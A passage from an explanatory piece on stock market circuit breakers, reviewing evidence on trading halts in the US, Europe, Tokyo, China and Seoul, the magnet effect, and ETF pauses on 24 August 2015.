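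When trading stopped, the order books were no thinner than usual. Over the next half hour, traders placed and cancelled far fewer orders than in a normal half hour. The buy orders waiting in an average stock shrank from 109,138 shares to 107,163, or about 2 percent. The number of stocks with no buy orders in the electronic book rose from 4 to 15, while every stock still had sell orders. The new buy orders were closer to the last price than the ones traders cancelled, so prices had a little more support nearby but less further down.

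Goldstein and Kavajecz found no evidence that the halt improved liquidity. They could not tell why so few orders arrived, because some traders may not have known that the exchange was still accepting them. The lack of orders is a problem for the theory that halts improve liquidity if traders knew and chose to wait, but not if the exchange had failed to explain a rule it had never used before.

The larger change came the next day. The table compares two measures of the average spread. One uses only limit orders in the electronic book, while the other uses the best prices offered by anyone, including traders on the exchange floor.

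| Day | Spread between limit orders | Spread including floor traders |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 27 October | $0.75 | $0.22 |
| Tuesday 28 October | $2.90 | $0.25 |
| Wednesday 29 October | $0.57 | $0.25 |

Many of Monday's limit orders expired at the end of the day, and traders did not replace them on Tuesday morning. Investors could still trade at reasonable prices because people on the exchange floor filled the gap, including specialists, market makers with a duty to keep trading orderly. Prices also rose quickly because there were few sell orders to slow them, which may help to explain the Dow's 337-point gain that day.

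The halt may have discouraged traders from placing limit orders on Tuesday, or they may have held back because they feared another halt. But a 554-point fall could have had the same effect without any halt, and one event is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### March 2020: orders arrived, and the market reopened

Traders made more use of the halts in 2020. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, examined the halt of 9 March and found that new orders arrived throughout it on Nasdaq and NYSE Arca. Arrivals on Nasdaq peaked five minutes before the reopening, when the exchange first published the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

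Just before the auction, the order book of QQQ, a large ETF, contained a bid at $205 and an offer at $187. In normal trading those two orders would have matched at once, but during the halt they waited, along with about 25,000 shares on each side that overlapped around $193. An auction can match all of these orders at a single price, which is the kind of help Greenwald and Stein had in mind. Continuous trading might have produced a string of trades anywhere between $187 and $205.

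However, only subscribers to the exchanges' own feeds could follow the orders during the halt, because the public data feed carried almost no updates. Connault also doubted that software needed 15 minutes, writing that "Long halts are designed for humans". He noticed moments when many orders vanished together while nothing else happened in the market, which could mean that a person had stepped in. But order records do not show whether a person made the decision, and he left it to traders to judge whether the 15 minutes were useful.

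The MWCB Working Group concluded that all four halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It relied on the prompt reopenings, the size of the auctions and how much prices moved from second to second.

The reopening auctions were smaller than a normal opening auction, as expected, since many stocks had already opened once that day. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as opening auctions in January 2020. The Working Group took this as evidence that the halts had not caused liquidity to disappear. But January is a low standard of comparison, because far more people wanted to trade in March. Before the opening bell on the halt days, trading in SPY, the largest S&P 500 ETF, was roughly five to nine times its January level.

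The report contradicts itself on price movements. It tracks the midpoint between the best bid and ask each second and compares the halt days with January 2020, before the crash, and with the turbulent period from 24 February to 1 May, excluding the four halt days. The main text says that after the reopenings, volatility settled near the level of the turbulent period and only ETFs and similar products came close to January levels, but the conclusions say that volatility in general settled near January levels.

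The two baselines differ widely, with SPY's average price range before the opening at 0.66 percent in January and 3.9 percent in the later period. The main text deserves more weight because it describes the data directly. On that reading, the market a few minutes after each halt was about as volatile as on other days that spring, but less volatile than in the minutes before the halt.

The exchanges and FINRA wrote the report, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. They knew the market well, but the exchanges were assessing a rule they ran themselves. The report has no estimate of what would have happened without the halts.

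One of its comparisons suggests that how a halt ends may matter as much as how it begins. After the reopenings, some funds soon hit the edge of their price bands and paused again. This happened less often on exchanges whose auctions had price limits that widened in steps than on Nasdaq, which did not yet have them. The funds may have differed in other ways, but Nasdaq has since added such limits.

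### Calmer than before, but perhaps not calmer than without a halt

The World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, was similarly favourable. Its *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* describes a study of stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500, before and after the March halts. Prices steadied and selling pressure eased after the halts, which affected both groups similarly. But firms that supply liquidity were more reluctant to return after a market-wide halt than after a pause in one stock.

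*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that market-wide halts raised volatility and widened spreads immediately after trading resumed. They also increased trading, particularly buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

Both findings can be right. Suppose volatility is 10 just before a halt and 6 in the first minutes after it, but would have dropped to 5 without one. A before-and-after comparison shows that volatility fell by 4, while a comparison with the no-halt case shows that the halt raised it by 1.

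The extra buying of stocks that had fallen sharply is the best evidence from March 2020 for the theory, because a halt is mainly meant to bring such buyers back. The effect is also hard to measure, because a market-wide halt stops every US stock at once and leaves none trading for comparison. Pauses in single stocks offer many more cases and better comparisons.

### Nasdaq: better prices, rougher trading

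Hautsch and Horvath started with all 1,513 pauses in Nasdaq stocks between June 2010 and June 2014. The period covers the original single-stock pauses and the first 15 months of LULD. They kept 195 pauses, in 166 stocks, with enough trading before and after to measure.

For comparison, they used 1,755 moves of more than 5 percent in five minutes in the same stocks between January 2009 and May 2010, before single-stock pauses existed. They matched each pause with about nine earlier moves in the same direction, then compared the changes:

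effect of the pause = change around the pause − change around the earlier moves

Suppose a stock's volatility rises from 40 to 200 around a pause, and rose from 40 to 120 around similar moves in 2009. The increases are 160 and 80, so the estimated effect of the pause is the difference between them, 80.

Hautsch and Horvath estimated that volatility after a pause was about twice what it would otherwise have been, and that it stayed high for around 30 minutes. Spreads were about 20 percent wider for the following hour. Some of each increase began before the pause. They concluded that pauses do not cool markets down, and kept that conclusion in the version published in 2019.

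The five-minute pause was still useful, because the orders traders placed during it carried information about where the price would settle. Traders normally cancel more than 80 percent of limit orders, but they cancelled only about 70 percent of those they placed during a pause. At least half of the orders placed during a pause were still there when trading resumed, so traders were not just testing the market. They also tended to trade against the move, buying after a fall and selling after a rise, more than they had in 2009.

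After rises, the price mostly held when trading restarted. The pattern was weaker after falls. The price implied by the waiting orders steadied during the pause but then tended to drop back once trading restarted, though individual cases varied widely.

### Europe: many halts and no control group

When a stock's price moves sharply, European exchanges usually switch the stock to an auction for a few minutes. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's securities regulator, found 8,896 such halts on 20 trading venues between April and December 2016. It compares the ten minutes before and after each of about 4,250 halts, excluding cases that would distort the measurements, such as halts in quick succession.

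Volatility was lower over the ten minutes after a halt, but not over the first two. Spreads were wider throughout, by an average of about 1.7 cents on a €50 stock in the first two minutes and 0.4 cents over the full ten. These are small changes, and the wider spreads fit what Hautsch and Horvath found.

The drop in volatility in the European study is weak evidence that halts calm trading, although it seems to contradict Hautsch and Horvath. The study has no control group, and volatility would be expected to fall from a peak with or without a halt. The researchers considered several control groups but rejected them. For example, they could not identify stocks that had narrowly avoided a halt, because most of the exchanges did not publish their triggers.

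The study's test of prices is more informative. The earlier trend did not predict all of the price change around each halt. The auction price captured about a third of the unpredicted part, compared with an eighth in scheduled midday auctions. So traders learned something during the halt, but they worked out most of the new price by trading afterwards.

On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, trading halted more than a thousand times in 429 stocks, and over half of the halts came within ten minutes of another in the same stock. Spreads narrowed afterwards by an average of about 17 cents on a €50 stock. Most of the improvement was in stocks that halted several times. For these, the comparison ran from before the first halt to after the last, so it covered more time. The halts may have helped buyers and sellers find each other, or the initial shock may have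 worn off.

### Tokyo: a comparison that comes from the price in yen

The strongest evidence that pauses can calm a stock comes from Japan. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied 500 of the largest companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. About 9 percent of trading days for these stocks began with a pause because the orders placed before the opening implied too large a move from the previous close.

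Tokyo sets its triggers in yen rather than percentages. If a 30-yen trigger applies to one stock at 1,000 yen and another at 1,400, the first pauses after a move of 3 percent and the second after about 2.1 percent. If both are about to open 2.5 percent lower, only the second pauses. A share's price in yen has little to do with how nervous its investors are, so this difference is a little like random assignment. Kasahara and Yamada used it to separate the effect of pausing from the effect of the news.

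A pause reduced volatility by an estimated 31 percent in the first half hour of trading, and by about 10 percent in a half hour that began 90 minutes later. Spreads also narrowed. A simple comparison without the yen adjustment would have shown the paused stocks to be more volatile, which is the error the method was meant to avoid.

Toyota's shares, for example, closed at 6,309 yen on 12 March 2020, and at 9:00 the next morning the waiting orders implied an opening price of 5,850, a fall of 7.3 percent. The exchange delayed the opening and widened the permitted price range every three minutes. New buy orders raised the price, and trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen, down 6.1 percent. Across all the pauses, traders reversed about 14 percent of the initial move before trading began, mainly by placing new limit orders at prices good enough to shift the balance of orders.

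Pauses calmed stocks in Tokyo but not on Nasdaq, and one possible reason is the size of the shock. The Tokyo triggers were moves of about 1.5 to 3 percent in large companies, mostly at the opening. The Nasdaq pauses followed moves of at least 5 percent, usually in smaller companies, and interrupted trading already under way. Another possible reason is that the studies made different comparisons. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that had pauses with an earlier one that did not, so their result includes anything else that changed after 2010, as well as any change in traders' behaviour because they knew a pause was possible. Kasahara and Yamada compared stocks under the same rule, so their result leaves out the effects of having the rule at all. Kasahara and Yamada acknowledge that neither study can show how much each difference matters.

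The Tokyo benefits were also smaller after price falls, in stocks that were already volatile and on mornings when the whole market moved sharply. Market-wide halts occur in these conditions, so a 31 percent reduction in volatility is a poor guide to what such a halt might achieve. Kasahara and Yamada suggest that potential buyers were afraid of "catching a falling knife".

### Whether more time would help

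If a halt works by giving people time to think, a longer one should work better. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *NASDAQ Trading Halts*, tested this on halts that Nasdaq called for company news. When stocks reopened the same day, after five minutes in which traders could post prices but not trade, spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. When stocks reopened the next day, after 90 minutes of posting prices, spreads hardly changed and volatility rose much less.

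The extra 90 minutes may not account for the whole effect, since investors also had the night to read the news. But that also supports the theory, because reading the news is a form of deliberation.

Hautsch and Horvath, by contrast, found that in the pauses they studied, the price implied by waiting orders moved to its new level soon after the pause began. They concluded that having a pause mattered more than how long it lasted. In Tokyo, half of the opening pauses ended within about three minutes. At that pace, much of the repricing probably came from software or from traders already at their desks.

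Whether a short pause helps may depend on what traders need to find out. A program can detect within seconds that a stock has fallen 6 percent while its competitors' shares have not moved. Reading an announcement about a failed drug trial and estimating the damage takes longer, and so does persuading a pension fund's committee to buy during a crash. A five-minute pause is therefore long enough for traders to spot an accidental price move, but responding to bad news takes longer than any short automatic halt allows.

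Even a halt that works may affect only how prices fall, and not how far. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (Lauterbach and Ben-Zion, 1993) examines the Tel Aviv exchange during the crash of October 1987. Halts there reduced the first losses and the excess of sell orders at the next day's opening, but had no effect on where prices ended up. That is a respectable result for a safeguard against panic, but it also means that a halt will not prevent a fall if the reason for the selling is still there when trading resumes.

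### Seoul in 2026: halts that had to be repeated

South Korea's market-wide rule halts trading when the market falls by 8, 15 or 20 percent. It did so repeatedly in 2026, though press reports disagree on how many times. In July, a halt on one day did not prevent another steep fall the next day, which halted trading again.

Two months earlier, on 27 May, investors in Seoul had gained access to new funds that multiply the daily return of a single company's stock. Such funds have to sell when the stock falls. Suppose a fund has $100 million of investors' money and aims for twice the stock's daily return, so it holds a $200 million position. If the stock falls 10 percent, the position shrinks to $180 million and the investors' money to $80 million. Twice $80 million is $160 million, so the fund has to sell $20 million of the stock to return to its target, whatever its managers think the company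 is worth.

A halt can bring in buyers, and if they push the price back up before the fund adjusts its position, the fund has less to sell. If they do not come, the fund still has $20 million to sell when trading resumes. Its selling can push the price lower, which leaves it with more to sell. Investors who borrowed to buy shares can face a similar problem, because their lenders may demand repayment after the price falls.

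The new funds amplify moves that something else has begun, so this arithmetic does not prove that they caused the July falls. It does show why time to think may not be enough. A halt can give information to the buyers in Greenwald and Stein's model, who stay away because they lack it, but a fund that must sell to meet its target already has all the information it needs.

Korean officials held an emergency meeting on 29 July. Officials can restrict the borrowing behind forced sales, which the halt rule cannot do. For example, they can limit how far a fund may multiply returns or require investors to put up more of their own money. These measures take far longer than a halt and work best when in place before prices start to fall.

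## When traders see the halt coming

A halt can affect prices before it begins. The US triggers are public, so traders can watch the market approach one, and some may hurry to sell while they still can. If their selling pushes the price down to the trigger, the rule has helped cause the halt, which economists call the magnet effect. This is a drawback of pre-commitment, because traders can only plan around a response they know in advance.

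### Why a holder might sell early

Suppose an investor who may need to sell today is watching the market fall towards a trigger. Selling now costs c, which covers the spread and any loss from accepting a poor price. If the investor waits, there is a chance p that a halt comes first, and being stuck with the shares would then cost L. It is better to sell now if

p × L > c

Imagine four holders who each own $100,000 of shares and would pay $500 to sell at once.

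| Holder | Loss if a halt comes first | Sells early once the chance of a halt passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fund that needs cash tonight | $5,000 | 10 percent |
| Trader who has borrowed to buy | $2,500 | 20 percent |
| Investor planning to sell this week | $1,000 | 50 percent |
| Saver who will not sell for years | $100 | Never |

Suppose trading halts when an index has fallen 7 percent. The index is down 5 percent, the chance of a halt is 5 percent, and nobody is selling early. Bad news then takes the index to 5.5 percent down and the chance of a halt to 12 percent. Funds that need cash sell, which takes the index to 5.9 percent down and the chance to 22 percent. Traders with borrowed money sell next, and the index reaches 6.4 percent down, with a 55 percent chance of a halt. Investors who had meant to sell later in the week now sell too, and the index reaches 7 percent down. The bad news accounted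 for only half a percentage point of the 2-point fall from 5 to 7 percent.

Buyers can stop this process. Nothing about the companies changed as the market's fall grew from 5.5 to 6.4 percent, so the shares had become cheap, and a saver who buys them loses little if a halt prevents selling. If savers buy what the funds are selling, the chance of a halt stays near 12 percent and nobody else has a reason to rush. A magnet effect therefore requires a shortage of buyers as well as frightened sellers. It also depends on the length of the halt, since most holders lose far less from a 15-minute wait than from a closure until the next morning.

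A halt becomes more likely as the market nears the trigger, even if nobody reacts to the trigger, because when the market is already down 6.9 percent, a small further drop will set off the halt. To demonstrate a magnet effect, a study has to show that prices move faster than they would in an equally bad market with no trigger nearby.

### Models of the rush

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam proposed an early model in 1994, which Jian, Zhu and colleagues summarise in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. In the model, some traders have to trade for reasons unrelated to the company, such as needing cash. Without a halt rule, they spread their orders over time. When a halt looks close, they bring the later orders forward.

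For example, a trader might have to sell 10,000 shares when every 1,000 sold pushes the price down by one cent. Selling them all at once lowers the price by 10 cents and costs an average of 5 cents a share, or $500. If the price recovers between orders, selling in two halves lowers it by only 5 cents each time and costs $250 in total. But a halt could leave the trader holding the second half, which would cost, say, another $2,000. Once the chance of a halt passes 12.5 percent, selling everything at once is cheaper, and the price drops 10 cents instead of 5.

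In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) get a similar result without assuming that anyone has to sell. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's payout will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. Without a halt rule, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. If optimists value it at $100 and pessimists at $90, and optimists have 80 percent of the wealth, the price is $98.

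Now suppose the market closes when the price hits a trigger. Optimists with debts could not sell during the closure, however bad the news, and might be unable to repay. So they have to sell enough shares to the pessimists to clear their debts by the time the market closes, at a price the pessimists will accept. In the example that price is $90, even though pessimists have only a fifth of the wealth.

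Everybody can foresee this, so the price starts to adjust before the trigger. Bad news makes the stock worth less, and it also makes it more likely that pessimists will soon set the price. This second effect is negligible far from the trigger and grows as the price approaches it, so the same news moves the price further. That raises volatility and makes the trigger easier to hit. The effect is stronger when pessimists hold less of the wealth. If they held half of it, the price would start at $95, only $5 above their valuation instead of $8.

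In this model, a tighter trigger has the benefit of making very large daily price swings less likely, though it makes medium-sized ones more likely. The basic model keeps the market shut until the end of the trading period, which the draft likens to a day, so it describes the US 20 percent trigger better than the 15-minute halts at 7 and 13 percent.

In the 2017 draft, a halt always leaves investors worse off, because they trade to share risk in a market with no flaws to correct, and a halt only blocks useful trades. The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), also allows for investors who trade mainly on mistaken beliefs, whom a halt can protect from their own bets. Whether a halt helps or harms investors overall depends on which motive matters more, and that cannot be determined from price data alone.

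According to Vereckey's article for the MIT Sloan business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers also tested the model's predictions on E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They found that as the market got closer to the nearest trigger, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. The increase in volatility sped up near the trigger, as the model predicts.

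These results fit a magnet effect, but a market near the trigger has usually fallen a long way that day, and big falls tend to be volatile with or without a halt rule. The US rule might allow a comparison because the 7 percent trigger lapses at 3:25 p.m. If traders are rushing to beat the halt, a market that is down 6 percent should be calmer at 3:30 than at 3:20, but falls that large are too rare for a convincing test.

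### China's four-day rule

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. That September the China Securities Regulatory Commission asked for public comments on a market-wide halt, and on 4 December it announced the rule. If the CSI 300 rose or fell 5 percent from the previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7 percent, the market would close for the day. The rule took effect on 1 January 2016, and the first trading day under it was Monday 4 January.

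Jian and colleagues give these times for the two days on which it operated:

| Event | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5 percent, trading halts | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | About 1:27 p.m. | About 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7 percent, market closes for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January the stock market was open for less than 15 minutes of a four-hour trading day. The regulator suspended the rule that day, effective the next morning. The market had lost more than 10 percent of its value in four trading days.

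The fall sped up sharply after each halt. On 4 January the index took over two hours of trading to lose the first 5 percent and six minutes to lose the next two percentage points. On 7 January the first 5 percent took 12 minutes of trading, and the next two points took about one minute.

The design gave holders a strong reason to sell quickly. When trading resumed, the index was only two points from a trigger that would lock them in until the next day, so L had become much larger. The US rule leaves six points between its first two triggers, and the second halt, at 13 percent, also lasts only 15 minutes. The US triggers of October 1997 were more like China's, because the second was not far below the first and closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports a belief at the time that this may have added to the selling after the first halt.

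Still, the speed of the second fall doesn't prove that fear of closure caused it. Sell orders may have built up during the 15 minutes and reached the market together, and the news may have been bad enough to push prices down anyway.

### What the Chinese data show

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in second-by-second records of futures on the CSI 300 and two other Chinese indexes. They compared the ten trading days before the rule with the four days under it, and tested whether futures behaved differently as the index approached the 5 percent trigger.

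They found no change in the direction of prices. Even very close to the trigger, the CSI 300 future fell in only about half of all minutes. Ordinary volatility did not change significantly either, but jumps, meaning sudden moves too large to be part of normal fluctuation, became more frequent. For the CSI 300 future, each percentage point closer to the trigger raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent. Trading volume increased near the trigger, but the supply of waiting orders did not.

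As a control, the researchers used an earlier large fall that would have triggered a halt if the rule had existed. Distance from the hypothetical trigger made no significant difference to jumps in that period. A test of the magnet effect needs this kind of comparison, and here it favours the effect.

The sample is very small, though. The CSI 300 future had ten jumps under the rule, and the researchers used them to estimate a model with 15 explanatory variables. The effect was also significant for the CSI 500 future but not for the SSE 50. The researchers left out everything after each day's first halt because it could have biased the results, so their findings cover the approach to 5 percent but not the much faster fall from 5 to 7 percent.

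Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, studied the index and individual stocks and found evidence that prices accelerated towards the trigger. They also studied a small group of stocks that rose to their daily price ceilings during the collapse. The pull towards those ceilings was stronger when a market-wide halt looked likely. On one measure, it was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the trigger. Buyers of a rising stock have a reason to hurry too, since a halt would stop them from buying.

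The two studies differ on whether prices accelerated smoothly, but both found some sign of a magnet effect. Two falls are too few to establish how much of the collapse the rule caused.

### The proposal to return to 10 percent

China's experience soon affected the US debate. In July 2016 a subcommittee of the SEC's advisory committee on market structure recommended raising the first US trigger from 7 percent to about 10 percent. The subcommittee cited evidence from abroad that a circuit breaker often "acts as a magnet rather than a cushion", and said selling in China had intensified as the market approached 7 percent.

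According to meeting notes from FindKnowDo (2016), the subcommittee also wanted the SEC to consider using futures prices instead of stock prices to measure the fall. Joseph Mecane of Barclays asked whether members were comfortable with a 10 percent trigger. Jamil Nazarali of the trading firm Citadel Securities said that representatives of individual investors had strongly supported the change.

The SEC (2016) transcript of the full committee's August meeting records the opposing argument, that the SEC lowered the first trigger from 10 percent because the old levels had not protected the market in the Flash Crash. But the 10 percent trigger had already lapsed for the day when the crash happened, so the crash is weak evidence that 10 percent was too high.

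Angel (2016), in *Comments to the SEC Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee*, supported a 10 percent threshold but wanted to measure the fall from the day's opening price. Overnight losses would then not count, which would avoid halts in the first seconds of trading. But a market that opened 9 percent lower and then fell another 9 percent would be down 17 percent without a halt.

The trigger stayed at 7 percent. If the trigger in March 2020 had been a 10 percent fall from the previous close, and prices had followed the same path, trading would have halted only on 16 March.

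### What four halts can show

The MWCB Working Group answered the subcommittee with evidence from March 2020. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 percent, then rose without reaching the 7 percent trigger. On the four days with halts it fell further after trading resumed, to lows unrelated to any trigger, and even on 16 March its loss stayed below 13 percent. The Working Group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. The one member who had also served on the 2016 subcommittee agreed that the data did not justify raising the trigger.

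These facts count against a strong magnet effect, in which the trigger pulls the market down whenever it gets near, but they are less useful for ruling out a weaker one. Between the start of the single-stock bands and early 2021, the index fell at least 6 percent on only five days, all in March 2020, and on four of them it went on to fall 7 percent. A magnet effect could explain this pattern, but futures had already hit their 5 percent overnight limit before three of the four halts, so the market was likely to open sharply lower on those mornings with or without the rule.

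That leaves 11 March, when the index turned back before reaching the trigger, and 18 March, when it fell for two hours and reached it. Two days with opposite outcomes are not enough to show whether being close to the trigger made prices fall.

Prices after the reopening also don't show whether traders rushed to sell before the halt. On 9 March the index's loss narrowed from 7 percent to 5.5 percent before widening again. The rebound could have come because hurried sellers had pushed prices too low, or because the halt had given buyers time to arrive. The later falls suggest that many people still wanted to sell, but some of them could also have rushed to sell before the halt.

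Researchers have also looked for hurried trading just before the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading at that point. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined nine halts in six countries that month. Price moves sped up substantially before the trigger, but trading volume fell in most cases.

Both findings could be true if buyers were withdrawing. Prices in a thin order book can move quickly towards a trigger with very little trading. Buyers have good reason to wait, since anyone who buys just before a halt can't sell until it ends.

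| Study | Market and period | As the trigger approached |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | US index futures, 2013–2020 | Volatility and volume rose |
| Jian and colleagues | Chinese index futures, January 2016 | More jumps and higher volume, with no change in direction or ordinary volatility |
| Wong and colleagues | Chinese index and stocks, January 2016 | Prices accelerated |
| Dong and colleagues | Nine halts in six countries, March 2020 | Prices accelerated, and volume mostly fell |
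| World Federation of Exchanges | US stocks, March 2020 | Traders held back |
| MWCB Working Group | S&P 500, March 2020 | No visible pull at 7 or 13 percent |

Volume rose in both studies of futures. Traders who want to get out quickly may sell futures first, while the underlying stocks trade less. But the studies cover different periods and rules, so this is only a guess.

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found the wider literature just as divided, for several reasons. Market-wide halts are rare, so most research uses the price limits on single stocks or futures, which differ between exchanges. Many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show what traders do in the last minutes before a trigger.

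Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can run the same market with and without a halt. Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, ran such an experiment with participants who feared a future shortage of cash and received news over time. When the news was unreliable, halts could make trading behaviour worse. The experiment shows that people can respond badly to a halt rule, but it doesn't measure how often professional traders do.

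A magnet effect probably exists under some conditions, and its strength probably depends on how long traders expect to be locked in. The falls that look most like a magnet effect, in 1997 and 2016, came after a first halt had left the market close to the threshold for closing for the rest of the day. Prices showed little sign of being pulled strongly towards the 15-minute US halts of 2020. The evidence for this pattern comes from only a handful of events, which is too few to establish it.

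### Trading around the trigger

Traders can also plan their sales around a known trigger. A fund with a large block of shares to sell might slow down as the index's fall nears 7 percent, to avoid a halt that would stop it from selling the rest. This would look like the holding back that the World Federation of Exchanges observed, and it would make a halt less likely. In a single stock, where the price band moves, a patient seller can sell slowly enough that the price never reaches the band's edge.

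A trader might instead want to cause a halt, for example to stop competitors from selling once the trader's own sales are finished. In a thinly traded stock this could cost little. In the invented $50 stock, whose band starts at $47.50, a trader who has pushed the price to the edge of the band needs to keep an offer there for 15 seconds. If nobody takes the offer, trading pauses. If the offer is for 400 shares and other traders take it, the trader has sold them for $2.50 less than they are worth and loses $1,000. Deliberately creating a false price is illegal, but the band works the same way whether a seller is manipulating the price or is frightened.

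One advantage of tying the market-wide halt to an index is that pushing down hundreds of large stocks at once would be far harder than pushing down a single product. The trading-firm members of the MWCB Working Group strongly preferred an index to a future or an ETF, because a brief imbalance of orders can distort the price of a single product. They were worried about false alarms, but a manipulator could exploit the same weakness. The 2016 idea of using futures prices would give up some of this protection, as the E-Mini's sudden drop in the Flash Crash suggests.

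These dangers follow from traders' incentives, and the evidence for them is much thinner than for the magnet effect.

### Changing what sets off the halt

With a wider trigger, the market comes near a halt less often but can fall further before trading stops. The right width depends on how much prices normally move. If an index typically moves 1 percent a day, a 5 percent trigger is five times a normal day's move. If it typically moves 2.5 percent, the same trigger is only twice a normal day's move, and ordinary bad news can bring the market close to a halt. Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the 2024 model, therefore recommends wider triggers in more volatile markets such as China's.

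Past prices can mislead the people who choose the width. Chen and colleagues point out in their draft that data from before a halt rule existed will understate how often the rule will take effect, because traders were not yet reacting to it. *Circuit breakers and market runs*, which models the choice of trigger, warns that a badly set trigger may cause a run instead of stopping it.

Another remedy is to base the trigger on something other than the fall in price. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), a price trigger pulls the price towards it, and a volatility trigger weakens this effect. But a volatility trigger could halt trading during a sharp recovery and miss a large, steady fall. Investors would also find it harder to tell how close a halt was, which might prevent a rush but would give them less reason to take smaller risks beforehand.

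Exchanges could also reduce the harm to traders caught by a halt. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 1992 proposal by the economist Ananth Madhavan to switch a troubled market to periodic auctions instead of closing it. Holders who missed one auction could sell in the next, so they would have less reason to rush. Recent trading volume and spreads would trigger the switch. However, nobody could trade between auctions, and the threshold for spreads would have to be set carefully because some stocks have wide spreads even on quiet days. For single stocks, Angel suggested gradually widening the price band instead of pausing trading. This would keep the market open but give traders less time to think.

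Chen would go further and have regulators look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working. He saw no obvious signs of that as the S&P 500 neared its trigger in March 2020, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. But a halt is no longer automatic if officials have to make that judgement during the crisis. Software could make it instead, though people would still have to define a broken market beforehand, and traders would learn the definition.

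Winkelmann (2025), who studied E-Mini futures, says that simple, transparent halt rules are attractive but delay the effect of news on prices and can create bad incentives. The present US rule limits those incentives by keeping its first two halts short and placing their triggers far apart. The 20 percent trigger gives traders more reason to rush, but the Working Group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about a magnet effect there.

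## Halts that cover only part of a system or act on wrong data

A halt with a well-chosen trigger can still fail if trading continues in markets it does not cover, or if the software compares the wrong number with the trigger. The first problem appeared in the Flash Crash, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading and orders moved to exchanges that had not slowed theirs. A pause under the limit up–limit down plan prevents this because it applies on every exchange. But funds, futures and options linked to a stock can keep trading while the stock is paused, or stop while it trades.

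### 24 August 2015: funds that stopped without their holdings

An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because large trading firms can swap ETF shares for the holdings, or the holdings for ETF shares. Suppose each share of an ETF represents $100 of stocks but trades at $95. A firm can buy ETF shares, hand them to the fund in return for the stocks, and sell the stocks for $100. Its buying pushes the ETF's price back up.

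To do this safely, the firm has to know what the stocks are worth and be able to sell them. If half of the holdings, by value, are not trading and may reopen 30 percent lower, the ETF share could be worth anything from $85 to $100. A firm that pays $95 might lose $10, so it will bid less than $85 or wait, and the ETF's price can fall well below the value of its holdings.

On 24 August 2015, US stocks opened sharply lower after several days of falls in the US and abroad. The price bands set off 1,278 trading pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, while 80 percent of such products had none. Mary Jo White, then SEC chair, said some exchange-traded products had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny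 on ETFs*. One investor who had placed orders to sell after a 15 percent loss sold at a loss of about 30 percent.

Missing stock prices explain only part of this. QQQ, the large ETF that tracks Nasdaq stocks, also swung violently, although every Nasdaq-listed stock opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy traced the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, and frequently traded funds were less likely to. Financial Advisor reported that the SEC also blamed market orders in its analysis.

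The pauses then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 has paused at $70, and so few orders arrive that it reopens there, making $70 its new reference price. Under the rules of the time, which NYSE's *Volatility Mechanisms* sets out, a heavily traded fund could trade within 10 percent of its reference price until 9:45 a.m. and within 5 percent after that. From 9:45, buyers could bid no more than $73.50. Nobody who knew the fund's value would sell at that price, so after 15 seconds it would pause again. If each reopening raised the price by only 5 percent, the fund would need eight reopenings to get back to $100. Meanwhile, a firm that had bought the fund cheaply could not sell it.

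The amendments of November 2017 were meant to prevent such repeated pauses. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) explains that making other exchanges wait for the listing exchange's auction gathers the available orders in one place, and that widening the auction's price limits in steps makes a fund less likely to reopen at a poor price. A group of trading firms and fund managers also said that narrowing the price bands at 9:45 had held back the recovery, and the SEC ended that practice in the same order.

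These changes deal with how a fund reopens. The plan still measures and pauses each security separately, so a fund can be paused while its holdings trade, or vice versa. Only a market-wide halt stops them together, and that requires the S&P 500 to fall 7 percent, which it did not do on 24 August 2015.

### Sterling in 2016: a pause that removed a price

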